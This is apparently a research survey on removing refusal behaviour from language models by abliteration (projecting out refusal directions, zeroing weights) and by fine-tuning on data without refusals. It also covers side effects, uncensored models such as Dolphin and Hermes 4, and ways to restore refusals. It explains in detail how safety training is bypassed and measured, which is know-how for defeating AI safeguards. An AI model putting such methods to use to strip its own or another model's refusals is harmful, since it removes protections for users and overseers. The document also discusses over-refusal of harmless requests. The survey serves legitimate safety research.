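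If safety training teaches refusal in this way, refusal would be spread out in the sense that an editor has no particular weight to restore. But an offset is a shift in the residual stream, and someone can cancel it without knowing which layers contributed to it, by stopping every layer from writing along one direction. So refusal could be widely distributed in the weights and still be easy to remove, and anyone who argues from "spread" has to say which kind they mean.

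Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) describe a change that would be harder to subtract in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They built an artificial language in which every input combines a task with an object, modeled on phrases like "design a bike" and "design a bomb", so that neither part is unsafe by itself. They trained a small transformer on this language and taught it to give an empty response to unsafe combinations. They then looked for similar effects in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

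Three methods of safety training made small changes to the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. These changes pushed unsafe inputs towards the null space of the weights, the set of vectors that a matrix maps to zero. For example, a matrix that maps (x, y) to (x, 0) has (0, 1) in its null space, so it removes whatever an input contains along that direction. The changes had little effect on safe inputs, or on unsafe inputs whose activations resembled those of safe ones.

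If a model refused only in this way, removing a direction would not stop it from refusing. A harmful request would differ from a harmless one by a signal that is missing downstream, and projection can only remove signals. An editor would have to repair the route that carries the missing signal. Real models may refuse partly in this way, but this can't be the full explanation. Wollschläger and colleagues stopped refusals in models including Llama 3 8B by removing a direction, so something in that model must still write a signal that makes it refuse.

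### Layers that compensate

An edit can also fail because the model makes up for it. Young cites experiments in which later layers partly compensated for a component that researchers had disabled, an effect called self-repair. The standard edit stops every layer from writing along the removed direction, so later layers can't restore the refusal signal there, and any repair has to use a different direction.

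There are signs that this can happen with refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites work by Prakash and colleagues from 2026 on "hydra" features, which stay dormant until someone suppresses the refusal features that come before them. The argument against clean removal depends on this kind of redundancy. Someone who measured the unedited model's activations would see one working direction and miss the spare, which would appear only after the first was removed.

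It is unclear how common such spares are, and Young did not measure self-repair in the models he edited. He does cite a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved the representation of refusal to an earlier layer but left it low-dimensional. Someone editing the model who looked for it in the original layer could have mistaken the move for a loss of structure.

### The first words of a reply

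A model learns in pretraining that text opening with an apology and "I can't" seldom goes on to give the requested instructions. Safety training can therefore produce a whole refusal by changing only how the reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) studied Gemma and Llama 2 models and found that standard safety training often concentrates its effect in the first few tokens of the reply.

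This makes refusal fragile, because a reply that begins as an answer tends to continue as one. It also makes refusal harder to locate. Safety training may have shaped only the first few tokens of a long refusal, and the rest may be ordinary continuation. A search for a refusal mechanism in the later tokens may find only the model's general tendency to finish what it has started, which should not be deleted.

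The shallow effect comes from how models are trained, and developers can change it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. A model trained this way could begin to answer and then refuse. Abliteration tools often rely on tests that look only at the opening of a reply, and those tests would miss the later refusal. The result does not imply that refusal occupies more dimensions in the model.

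Even where refusal is shallow, recognition of harm seems to persist. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that open an assistant's turn, inserted them partway through harmful replies, and read the activations there. These activations made harmful and harmless text easier to tell apart as the reply went on, although the signal was much weaker in the reply's own tokens. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found at the start of a reply: the model has information about harm throughout but uses it mainly at a few fixed places.

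### Is the ability to do harm compressed or entangled?

If safety training mostly adds a bypass, the ability to write harmful answers is still in the model and, like refusal, might be either concentrated or mixed in with everything else. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They adapted the two-score method that Wei and colleagues had used on refusal in 2024. With it, they identified weights that help the model produce harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set those weights to zero.

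Zeroing just 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters, sharply reduced harmful answers under several methods of getting past refusal. With refusal disabled as well, the model often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. Zeroing weights chosen for malware alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so the different kinds of harmful output depend on some of the same weights.

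The edit reduced performance, most of all in following instructions, and made the models more cautious, so they refused some harmless questions about financial advice. It also did not erase the targeted ability, because training on harmful examples largely restored it. Still, the method cannot isolate every kind of ability, since Orgad and colleagues could not use it to remove factual knowledge without wider damage.

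They also compared chat models with their pretrained versions. Reducing harmful answers generally lowered accuracy on trivia questions much more in the pretrained versions than in the chat versions, where the loss was small. In OLMo 3 7B, which has checkpoints from each stage of training, this separation between harmful answers and trivia knowledge emerged gradually. Before preference training, it mostly disappeared once the model no longer refused, but from the DPO stage onwards it remained. Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, did not show it. The researchers infer that safety training itself compresses the mechanism that produces harmful answers, though they acknowledge that this is hard to distinguish from the effect of more training in general.

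This result can be reconciled with *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, which searched only for linear subspaces. Orgad and colleagues picked out individual weights, which can be scattered across a model without forming a separate subspace.

Orgad and colleagues could impair either refusal or harmful generation while leaving the other intact, and the two sets of weights barely overlapped. Removing refusal from such a model should therefore preserve its ability to answer harmful requests. They traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers, while harmful generation depended on many more.

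## What else changes when refusal is edited out?

The second premise of the argument against clean removal is that the parts of a model that carry refusal also carry other behaviour. If so, a model that has lost its refusals should also differ from the original in ways unrelated to declining requests. Most of the published evidence is exam scores, which are easy to collect. Some of the arithmetic scores look alarming.

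### A nineteen-point fall in arithmetic

Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four editing tools on sixteen chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After editing, changes in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 points. Both extremes came from the same model, Yi 1.5 9B, which solved 70.89% of the problems before editing. Its accuracy rose to 72.40% with a tool that makes a single pass through the weights, but fell to 52.08% with one that tries many versions of the edit and keeps the best by its own measures. The change in accuracy therefore depends on the editing method at least as much as on the model.

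Young checked whether the tools would run on sixteen models. He reported refusal rates for eight of them, and only three had a full set of scores from before the edit, so nine edited models can be compared with their originals. The table gives the changes in GSM8K scores in percentage points.

| Model | Original score (%) | Search-based tool | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
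| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Each score has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so seven of the nine changes, including the apparent gain, could be due to chance. The other two came from the search-based tool. Its average loss was 7.81 points, but only 2.31 without Yi.

Young suggests that refusal may overlap with mathematical reasoning. Two other edits to Yi barely affected its arithmetic, but that is evidence against an overlap only if they also removed its refusals, since an edit that did nothing would also preserve arithmetic. Young gives refusal rates only for the search-based tool, which left Yi refusing 25 of 100 harmful requests.

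Yi's lower score on word problems could also have come from a slight disturbance anywhere in the model, without any special link between refusal and arithmetic. A word problem takes several steps, and one mistake spoils the answer. If a problem took seven steps and the model got each one right 95% of the time, it would solve about 70% of such problems. At 91% per step, it would solve 52%. Those are roughly Yi's scores before and after the edit. The same edit lowered Yi's scores by only about 1.5 points on each of two multiple-choice tests, where small errors have less room to build up.

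For the eight models with refusal rates, Young also measured drift, meaning how far the edit moved the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Models that drifted further tended to refuse more harmful requests after the edit, with a correlation of 0.87. The two that drifted furthest still refused 42 and 54 of 100 requests, while the one that drifted least refused 16. We would expect the opposite if drift were simply a result of removing refusals. It seems that in some models a search can do a lot of damage and still not find a good edit. Refusal may be more entangled with other behaviour in those models, but the search may also have just been unlucky, since Young ran it only once per model.

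### Careless execution

Poor scores might only reflect a badly done edit. A forum replication in 2026 tested this possibility on Qwen3.5-27B. A popular edited version of the model already existed, and its maker had described the implementation as crude. The experimenter attributed the crudeness to a direction that was picked by rule of thumb and never checked. For comparison, the experimenter made a second version using the method of Arditi and colleagues, which screens many candidate directions and rejects those that disturb replies to harmless prompts. The experimenter predicted in advance that crudeness would account for about 75% of the popular version's drop on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

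The original model answered 329 of the benchmark's 817 questions correctly, the crude version 282 and the careful version 288. The careful version therefore recovered six of the 47 lost questions, about an eighth, and a second way of scoring the benchmark gave nearly the same proportion. Judging by stock refusal phrases, the original refused 35 of 39 harmful requests, the crude version seven and the careful version none, so the careful version did not keep its score by keeping its refusals.

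The experimenter's conclusion that about 88% of the loss was intrinsic to abliteration is too strong, because the careful version followed only one recipe. Wollschläger and colleagues had roughly halved the average loss on the same benchmark by training a direction instead of computing it from averages, so some of the loss comes from using an averaged direction rather than from removing refusal itself. The result also comes from one model and one benchmark, which was already the one most likely to suffer. It does show that screening on harmless prompts offers limited protection, since the chosen direction had passed that screen and the model still became worse at rejecting falsehoods.

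### Decisions with nothing to refuse

Exams have right answers, so they measure ability but capture little of a model's disposition, which is what it tends to do when the evidence leaves the choice open. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) measured disposition with a task where ability hardly matters.

Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, in which language models read about companies and debate them. For the experiment, he held every step fixed except the last. A model acting as the fund's research director received four analysts' briefs and a debate transcript, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence from 0 to 1 and write one sentence against its own decision. Weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a stable difference between two models on this task reflects different inclinations.

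He used Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion), each in its official version and in an edited version from the same maker. Each model made 5,400 calls (60 companies over 18 weeks, repeated five times), for 21,600 in all. The two unedited models never refused in their 10,800 calls, so an edit that removed only refusal should not have changed the results.

The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). The intervals treat each week as a single observation, a cautious choice because the calls within a week share the same market news. The edited models showed no more skill than the originals, and no version did better than holding the market index.

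The Warsaw market rose over the period, but that doesn't explain the gap in optimism, because both versions of each model received the same evidence. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

Much of Fafuła's work went into making sure that the edit was the only difference within each pair. He ran all four models with the same software, numerical precision and prompt, and checked that they received the same tokens. The check revealed that the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded that model's whole run and repeated it with the right template. An earlier pilot, which compared two files compressed by different programs, seemed to show that the edit removed doubt, but that finding partly reversed with clean files. Anyone who compares a downloaded edited model with the original could mistake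 differences like these for effects of the edit.

The edited models did not simply get worse at following instructions, either. All four models always replied in the required format, and Qwen's two versions did equally well on every instruction-following check. The edited Gemma did worse than the original on one check, naming a concrete price or level at which it would change its mind in 85% of its replies, down from 95%.

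Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported only the one about optimism as registered. He also predicted that edited models would make fewer calls with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but such calls made up at most 0.2% of any model's total, too few for a meaningful test. When he raised the threshold to 0.60 after seeing the data, the edited Gemma made more low-confidence calls than the original (30% versus 16%).

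The remaining prediction was that edited models would express less doubt when criticising their own decisions. Both models used fewer words of risk and uncertainty but more words like "although" and "despite". The combined count rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen. Fafuła had also promised to finalise the word list before the run but did not, so he treats this result as exploratory.

He puts the most weight on stated confidence, which on average fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma and rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen. He argues that if the edit merely made models less inhibited, confidence should have risen in both. The Gemma change is statistically clear but very small, so it is safer to say that Qwen became noticeably more confident and Gemma did not. That is still evidence against a uniform loss of inhibition, and it means nobody can predict the effect on a new model without measuring it.

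The optimism result is good evidence that these two edits were not selective, but weaker evidence that refusal shares components with other behaviour. A feature for danger might respond to a brief about a company's debts, too weakly to cause a refusal but enough to make the model cautious. Removing that feature would then make the model more optimistic. But an arbitrary edit of the same size might have had the same effect, and Fafuła did not test one.

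*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does include such a control. Researchers plant the activation pattern for a concept inside a running model and test whether the model detects it. The paper reports that removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested, with peak gains of 14.6 to 58.2 points, while removing a random direction of matched size mostly gave no improvement. The peaks make the effect look stronger than it was on average, and in one model the average gain was negligible. Still, the control ties the effect to the refusal direction. A search for damage would have missed this side effect because it was an improvement.

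Fafuła acknowledges his study's limits. He tested two model families on one task, in Polish, with one persona, over one 18-week period. One maker produced both edits and has not fully published the procedure. The same maker's edit of Qwen3.5-27B served as the crude version in the forum replication, so more careful edits might shift disposition less. Fafuła also did little to check how thoroughly the edits had worked, beyond trying six sensitive prompts to confirm which version was which. He allows that the optimism may be a more general positivity unrelated to finance. That would fit the anecdote about edited models with a "bubbly persona", but checking it would require a test outside finance.

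### Compliance without competence

Young's 2026 study takes its example of compliance without competence from *Ablating Safety* (Isaac David and Arthur Gervais, 2026). In that experiment, a security-task score rose from 0.46 to 0.50, while unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47. The experiment is narrower than those figures suggest.

David and Gervais projected the refusal direction out of the activations at one layer while the model ran, without editing any weights, so later layers could add it back. They tested three very small versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Each received 30 authorised defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, along with 20 ordinary tasks and ten requests for misuse. Of the 30 replies to misuse requests across the three models, the number counted as unsafe rose from three to 14. A simple rule counted a reply as unsafe if it did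 not refuse and contained procedural language, so the rise doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

The two scores also cover different requests. The security score covers the defensive tasks, of which the models refused only 17% before the intervention and 11% after it. Even if every newly answered task had earned full marks, the score would have risen by only about 0.06, so a rise of 0.04 does not show that the new answers were bad. Most of the missing marks were for tasks the models had attempted and got wrong.

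As a control, removing a random direction also cut refusals of the defensive tasks to 11% and gave a score of 0.47, which makes the gain look even smaller. But unsafe compliance stayed at 0.10 with the random direction removed, so its large rise when refusal was edited out does seem to be specific to refusal.

The average also combines gains and losses. The security score rose from 0.53 to 0.59 in the middle-sized model and from 0.39 to 0.54 in the largest, so given the average, it must have fallen by about 0.09 in the smallest. In a pilot with fewer prompts, it had fallen in all three. On four repair tasks that the researchers checked by running the code, the pass rate was one in four both with and without the intervention. So David and Gervais have good reason to warn that compliance is not competence, but their experiment doesn't show how well a larger edited model would answer what it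 used to refuse.

A better design uses questions whose answers researchers can score. Young cites a study in which researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics and then bypassed the refusals. Accuracy fell by up to 92%. The models had been able to answer the questions correctly, so the loss came from the method used to bypass the refusals. However, the researchers used prompts instead of weight edits, and a prompt that bypasses refusals may reduce accuracy in ways that an edit would not.

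In other cases, the model more likely doesn't know how to do what was asked. Young also cites work on edited coding models that agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs. Their size limited how often they succeeded, which their refusals had hidden before the edit. In his own tests on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, a second automatic judge classed 75.1% of the replies that were not refusals as harmful. The remaining quarter neither refused nor, by that judge's standard, gave the harmful help requested.

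### Warnings that stay behind

Edited models sometimes answer a dangerous request but still warn against it. In an appendix to his 2025 comparison, Young examined 900 replies that six edited models gave to harmful prompts. An automatic classifier labelled 12% to 37% of each model's replies as disclaimers, meaning they attempted an answer while noting dangers or limits.

These warnings make refusal hard to count. A search for stock phrases found that 72.2% of replies were not refusals, while the classifier, which counted a disclaimer as an answer, put the figure at 95.7%. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5 7B, whose edited version still refused half of the requests according to the phrase search but none according to the classifier. Nobody checked the replies by hand, so it isn't certain which method was more accurate. In Young's 2026 study, warnings often came late in long answers.

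The opposite mistake is to count refusal as removed when only its wording has changed. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a small model that, after researchers disabled some of its neurons, mostly stopped saying it was unable to assist and instead said that what the user asked for was illegal and unethical. It still gave no help, but a search for first-person refusals would have counted the edit as a success.

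Refusal means declining a request, so a warning attached to a full answer is not a refusal. The warning does suggest that the edited model still recognises harm, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm separately from the decision to decline. This is evidence against the strongest form of the second premise, because if everything connected with caution were in the same place as refusal, the edit should have removed the warnings too. The remaining warnings might please someone who wanted a selective edit, though they would disappoint anyone who wanted a model that never moralises.

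Political bias can also survive the edit. Young cites a study in which an edit removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that varied with the script the prompt was written in. A model can mislead without refusing, so an edit that targets refusal won't necessarily correct this.

### What small average losses leave out

Defenders of the surgical view are right that well-made edits change average exam scores very little. Across the 42 edited models in Young's 2026 study, the average change on five benchmarks ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. In his earlier comparison, the two single-pass tools lowered arithmetic scores by only 0.13 and 0.28 points on average. Most people asking an edited model ordinary questions would not notice losses of that size.

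However, an average can hide a serious loss in the one area a user cares about. One of the 42 models lost 13.2 points on a programming benchmark, which by itself lowers an average of five benchmarks by only 2.6 points.

Short multiple-choice tests only require a model to rank a few given answers, so they are weak evidence of whether it can follow a long chain of reasoning or keep track of a long document. They can also miss changes in how a model describes itself. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction left accuracy on a multiple-choice exam within 2.1% of the original but changed the models' recognition of their own intentions. In the smaller models, removing a random direction had some of the same effect on this recognition.

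Accuracy can also be blind to a change of disposition for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose a model bets on a rise with probability p, share prices rise with probability u, and the bets carry no real information about the outcome. The share of correct bets is then

h = pu + (1 − p)(1 − u)

If u is one half, h is one half whatever the value of p, so a model that goes from betting on a rise 50% of the time to 62% of the time gets the same score. Fafuła could see a shift of that size only because he counted the bets. Someone who used the edited model as an agent would be acting on those bets.

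The most awkward gap in the evidence is whether an edited model correctly answers the questions it used to refuse. A general exam contains almost no such questions, so a good score shows only that the edit preserved the model's other abilities. Testing the newly available answers directly would mean checking whether dangerous instructions work, which researchers have good reason not to do. It would be safer to test questions that the original model refused unnecessarily, such as those about pain relief in palliative care, because an expert can mark the answers and correct ones harm nobody.

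## What does fine-tuning on answers without refusals do instead?

Those who argue that refusal can't be cleanly removed recommend fine-tuning the model on conversations in which the assistant always answers. This makes refusals rarer without finding or deleting what causes them, so the tendency to refuse may remain in the model.

### Learning by competition

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, write the quantity that this kind of training reduces as

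L = −E[log p(y | x)]

Here x is a request in the training data, y is its reply, p(y | x) is the probability the model gives that reply, and E is an average over the data. The formula has no term for refusals. Training makes them less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so raising the probability of the reply in the data lowers the total probability of the others.

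For example, suppose a model can open its reply in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. It gives each opening a score, called a logit. If the refusal leads by g, the probability of refusing is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

If the refusal's logit is 3 higher than the answer's, the probability of refusing is 0.95. Training on an answer raises the answer's logit and lowers the refusal's, each in proportion to the probability of refusing. With a step size of 1, both logits move by 0.95, so the refusal's lead falls from 3 to about 1.1 and the probability of refusing falls to 0.75. Three more steps lower it to 0.40, 0.23 and then 0.16.

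Each fine-tuning step lowers the refusal rate by less as refusals get rarer. The rate falls to about 0.05 after ten steps and to 0.01 after about 50, but it never reaches zero.

The same training does very little on a harmless request, because the model would almost always answer it anyway. If the model would refuse to give a soup recipe with probability 0.01, a unit step moves each logit by only 0.01, and the probability falls to 0.0098. A training set of soup recipes can therefore contain no refusals and still teach the model almost nothing about refusal directly. The loss depends only on the requests in the data, so a model could refuse every other request and have the same loss.

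Any wider effect has to come from generalisation, which happens because the model uses the same weights for every request. In the simplest case, the refusal's lead is the dot product of a vector of weights and the request's activation h, scaled to length 1. A unit step on request 1 then changes the lead on request 2 by

−2p₁(h₁·h₂)

where p₁ is the probability of refusing request 1. For the soup recipe, with p₁ = 0.01 and a generous overlap of 0.5, each step lowers the lead on a dangerous request by 0.01. Wiping out a lead of 3 would take at least 300 such steps, each weaker than the last.

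In practice, most of the loss on a harmless example comes from differences between its wording and the model's own, and the weight changes that correct the wording can disturb refusals as a side effect. Standard safety training also tends to work through the first few tokens of a reply, so a general change in how replies begin could affect refusals too. This may be why results vary so much. Fine-tuning on harmless examples removed most refusals from Wei and colleagues' Llama 2 model, while EdgeRunner's military tuning of gpt-oss-20b removed almost none.

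### Three starting points

Whether fine-tuning has to overcome earlier safety training depends on the starting model. A base model has had only pretraining, so a developer who turns it into an assistant using data without refusals has no safety training to overcome. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend a similar approach, a complete post-training run without safety data.

An aligned chat model has already learned to refuse dangerous requests, perhaps with a probability of 0.95 or more, so further training on answers has to make answering more likely than refusing. This is teaching around refusal in the strict sense. Some developers publish only the finished chat model, not the base version, and then this is the only kind of fine-tuning available to others.

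Some laboratories also train an internal "helpful-only" model to follow instructions but not to refuse, and use it to test for dangerous abilities. It would be close to the ideal comparison for a model altered to remove refusal, but outsiders can rarely use it.

People share both fine-tuned base models and fine-tuned chat models as "uncensored", so a user can't tell from the label whether the original model had any safety training to remove.

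### Leaving the refusals out

Eric Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023) explained why many open-weight chat models of the time refused requests. Their makers had trained base models on ChatGPT-written conversations that included refusals, and from these the new models learned when to refuse and how to word it. Hartford's remedy was to remove the refusals from the training data and otherwise repeat the original training.

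Hartford thought refusals were sensible in a public web service, but he gave four reasons for wanting models without them. He believed that ChatGPT's outlook was American and progressive, and that other groups deserved their own models. He also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters, and that people should control the software on their own computers. Finally, he argued that anyone who wants to add their own values has to start with a model that has none built in, an idea he called composable alignment.

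Composable alignment assumes that a base model trained on filtered data has no alignment of its own. Hartford filtered out biased answers as well as refusals, so the approach also requires someone to decide which answers are neutral. A reader asked whether this would just replace one bias with the bias of whoever did the filtering. This concern applies less to filtering refusals, which are easier to recognise than bias.

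Hartford's models cast doubt on the first assumption. In the discussion thread *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that one of his Dolphin models refused to explain how to make an illegal drug. Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that the training data contained no refusals, and that training a model to be uncensored would require many examples of unethical answers, which he was unwilling to give it. He had tried starting from the chat version of Mistral, disliked the result, and retrained from the base model. The refusal therefore probably didn't come from Mistral's chat training, though his filter may have missed some refusals in the data.

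He attributed it to leanings in the base model that he could not undo. In his model card for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, he also concedes that no model is "truly uncensored". The two-option example shows why filtering would leave such leanings in place. If the data contains few dangerous requests, training hardly changes how the model handles them.

### Refusals from pretraining

The user made a good counterargument, that the base version of Mistral didn't refuse to complete anything, but a base model continues a document, so whether it refuses depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests formatted as conversations with an assistant. On average, the models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless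 requests. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases at the start of each reply, so they may have missed some.

In two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the refusals depended on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. Removing the direction from the base model's activations almost eliminated its refusals, and adding it made the model refuse over 88% of the harmful requests. A direction computed from the chat model worked in the base model, so chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

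These base models may have learned from ChatGPT's refusals too, because developers trained them after ChatGPT's release, when its replies were all over the web. Commenters added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that Alibaba had included synthetic text and instruction examples in the data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the test. Today's base models may therefore not be trained on just raw web text.

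LLaMA 1 7B's refusals are harder to attribute to ChatGPT output in its training data, because its web text dates from before ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones of its chat version, and removing the refusal direction did not stop them. When the researchers added a direction computed from the base model's own activations, it often replied that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Chat training seems to have created a new way of refusing in this case. But the base model also made many elementary mistakes, so the differences may just reflect its weakness.

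Another test in the comments used Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests by default. When a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence. One commenter suggested that assistants often turn down harmful instructions, so a model that predicts an assistant's reply will predict refusals. Another thought a model would predict fewer refusals if the character were a henchman.

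If that is right, a model can learn to refuse by learning to play an assistant, which is the role that fine-tuning on helpful conversations teaches a base model. A developer could then filter every refusal out of the training data and still end up with a model that refuses more than the base model did. The Pythia result is only weak evidence for this, since it came from a prompt and not from training. Kissane and colleagues also warn that base models are sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so the exact refusal rates matter less than the fact that base models refuse at all.

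The finding also matters for helpful-only models, because they start from the same kind of pretraining. One commenter argued that testers have to fine-tune such a model towards an attacker's goal to see all its dangerous abilities. Another replied that testers can get past refusals without fine-tuning, although fine-tuning helps draw out stronger abilities. They disagree about competence, since a model that merely lacks refusals may still perform below its full ability on a harmful task.

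### Hermes 4 and R1 1776

Later projects had broader aims than removing refusals. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of "neutrally-aligned" general-purpose models from Nous Research, a developer of open-weight models. The team wanted the models to reason at length and follow instructions well, and refusal was one of many things they tested.

For that test, Hermes 4's developers wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify the refusals. A higher score means fewer refusals, except in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. Refusing raises the score in those categories, evidently because the developers did not want a model that answers everything. The largest version of Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored 57.1 when it reasoned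 before replying and 43.2 when it didn't. Llama 3.1 405B scored 21.7, GPT-5 11.3 and Grok 4 51.3.

The score of 57.1 is not a compliance rate, because it counts refusals as successes in the three reversed categories. If all 32 categories are about the same size, those three make up about 9% of the prompts, and Hermes 4 must have refused between 37% and 47% of the rest with reasoning, and between 52% and 63% without it. Most other models refused far more often, but these rates are still high for a model that people often call uncensored. Nous Research also wrote the test, and designed it around the kinds of refusal it wanted to reduce.

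The smallest Hermes 4 scored 74.3 with reasoning and 39.9 without, which shows how much refusal can vary within one set of weights. Qwen3 14B, the corresponding model from Alibaba, had a smaller gap, with scores of 42.2 and 23.4. Fine-tuning evidently didn't delete refusal from the Hermes model's weights, since it still refuses often when it answers without reasoning.

It is less clear whether Hermes 4 is an example of teaching around. Teknium and colleagues say the smallest model started from the base version of Qwen3 14B, but describe the other two as starting from "the 405B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1". If those were also base versions, the comparison with Llama 3.1's score shows the effect of different post-training on similar pretrained models, not what happens to a model's existing refusals.

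R1 1776, from the search company Perplexity, did start from a finished model, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity aimed to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. This is much narrower than removing refusals, and it is partly a different problem, because a model that recites an official position has replied to the question and so, by the usual definition, hasn't refused. Leaving refusals out of the training data would not correct such replies, so Perplexity had to supply better ones.

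Perplexity tested the result on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models to judge whether replies were evasive or sanitised. It reports that the model engages with the sensitive topics and matches the original R1 in mathematics and reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company did not disclose exactly where the new answers came from, so outsiders can't fully assess them. The reader's question to Hartford applies more strongly here because the training replaces one account of a disputed subject with another.

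An independent audit, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), also found the change to be fragile. It examined Perplexity's model after quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Quantisation is supposed to leave behaviour nearly unchanged, but it altered the pattern of censorship enough to undermine the claim that the model was uncensored.

The two-option example suggests how this could happen. After ten steps of training on answers, the answer opening's logit is only 2.8 higher than the refusal opening's, because each step changes the logits less as refusals become rare. A disturbance of 2.8 logits toward refusal would make the two openings equally likely again. If training had deleted the old behaviour, rounding errors could not bring it back. But the audit doesn't establish this mechanism, and a large enough disturbance can change any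 model's answers.

### Bringing refusals back

A more direct way to look for what remains is to try to restore it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, reversed abliteration. They changed each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

where s is a direction of length 1 computed from harmful and harmless requests, w̄ is the average row of W, and α sets the strength. For an input x, the new matrix adds α(w̄·x)s to its usual output, which on average pushes the residual stream towards refusing. The researchers call this rank-one safety injection.

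They tried it on four of the Dolphin models, which refused too rarely to yield a good direction. So they gave each model a system prompt with instructions to reject harmful requests, computed the direction with the prompt in place, edited the weights, and then removed the prompt. For comparison, they also computed a direction without the prompt. The table gives the percentage of replies to 550 harmful requests that a separate model judged safe.

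| Dolphin 3.0 model | Before the edit | Edited, direction found with the prompt | Edited, direction found without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

Before any editing, three of these "uncensored" models already gave safe replies to at least half of the harmful requests (first column). Some of those replies may have been vague or useless answers instead of refusals, since the judge assessed whether a reply was safe, not whether the model declined.

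The edit then raised the figure by 22.5 to 36 points, and the models still answered at least 99.4% of harmless requests. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that uncensored models keep a latent safety direction strong enough to override their fine-tuning. The results show that the models can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and produce refusals. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who trained models to answer harmful requests and found that the models' internal representation of harm hardly changed.

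These results don't by themselves show that the earlier safety training survived fine-tuning, because the researchers computed the direction from refusals that the system prompt created. Wang and colleagues found that when a model refuses everything on instruction, its refusals barely depend on the directions for safety refusals, so a direction found using a prompt need not be left over from safety training. When the researchers left out the prompt, three of the four models became less safe. Only the Llama 3.1 8B model improved, and the researchers suggest that its safety signal may have survived the fine-tuning.

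Even that signal may come from pretraining, as it did in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, rather than from safety training. Hartford built at least one earlier Dolphin from a base model. If these four also started from base models, they never had a chat developer's safety training.

Tests with disguised requests give another reason for doubt. On one set, attacks succeeded against the Llama 3.1 8B Dolphin 90.3% of the time before the edit and 82.3% after it, compared with 0.3% against Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Amplifying the refusal direction made the Dolphin model's replies to all 550 of the earlier requests safe, but it restored little of the robustness that Meta's training had produced. If that robustness was still latent in the model, the edit mostly failed to recover it.

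### Do models drift back?

Ji and colleagues propose that language models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. The theory doesn't predict that refusals will return after fine-tuning on answers without them, although people could read it that way.

They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the softer one stretches more, and stiffness times stretch is equal for the two:

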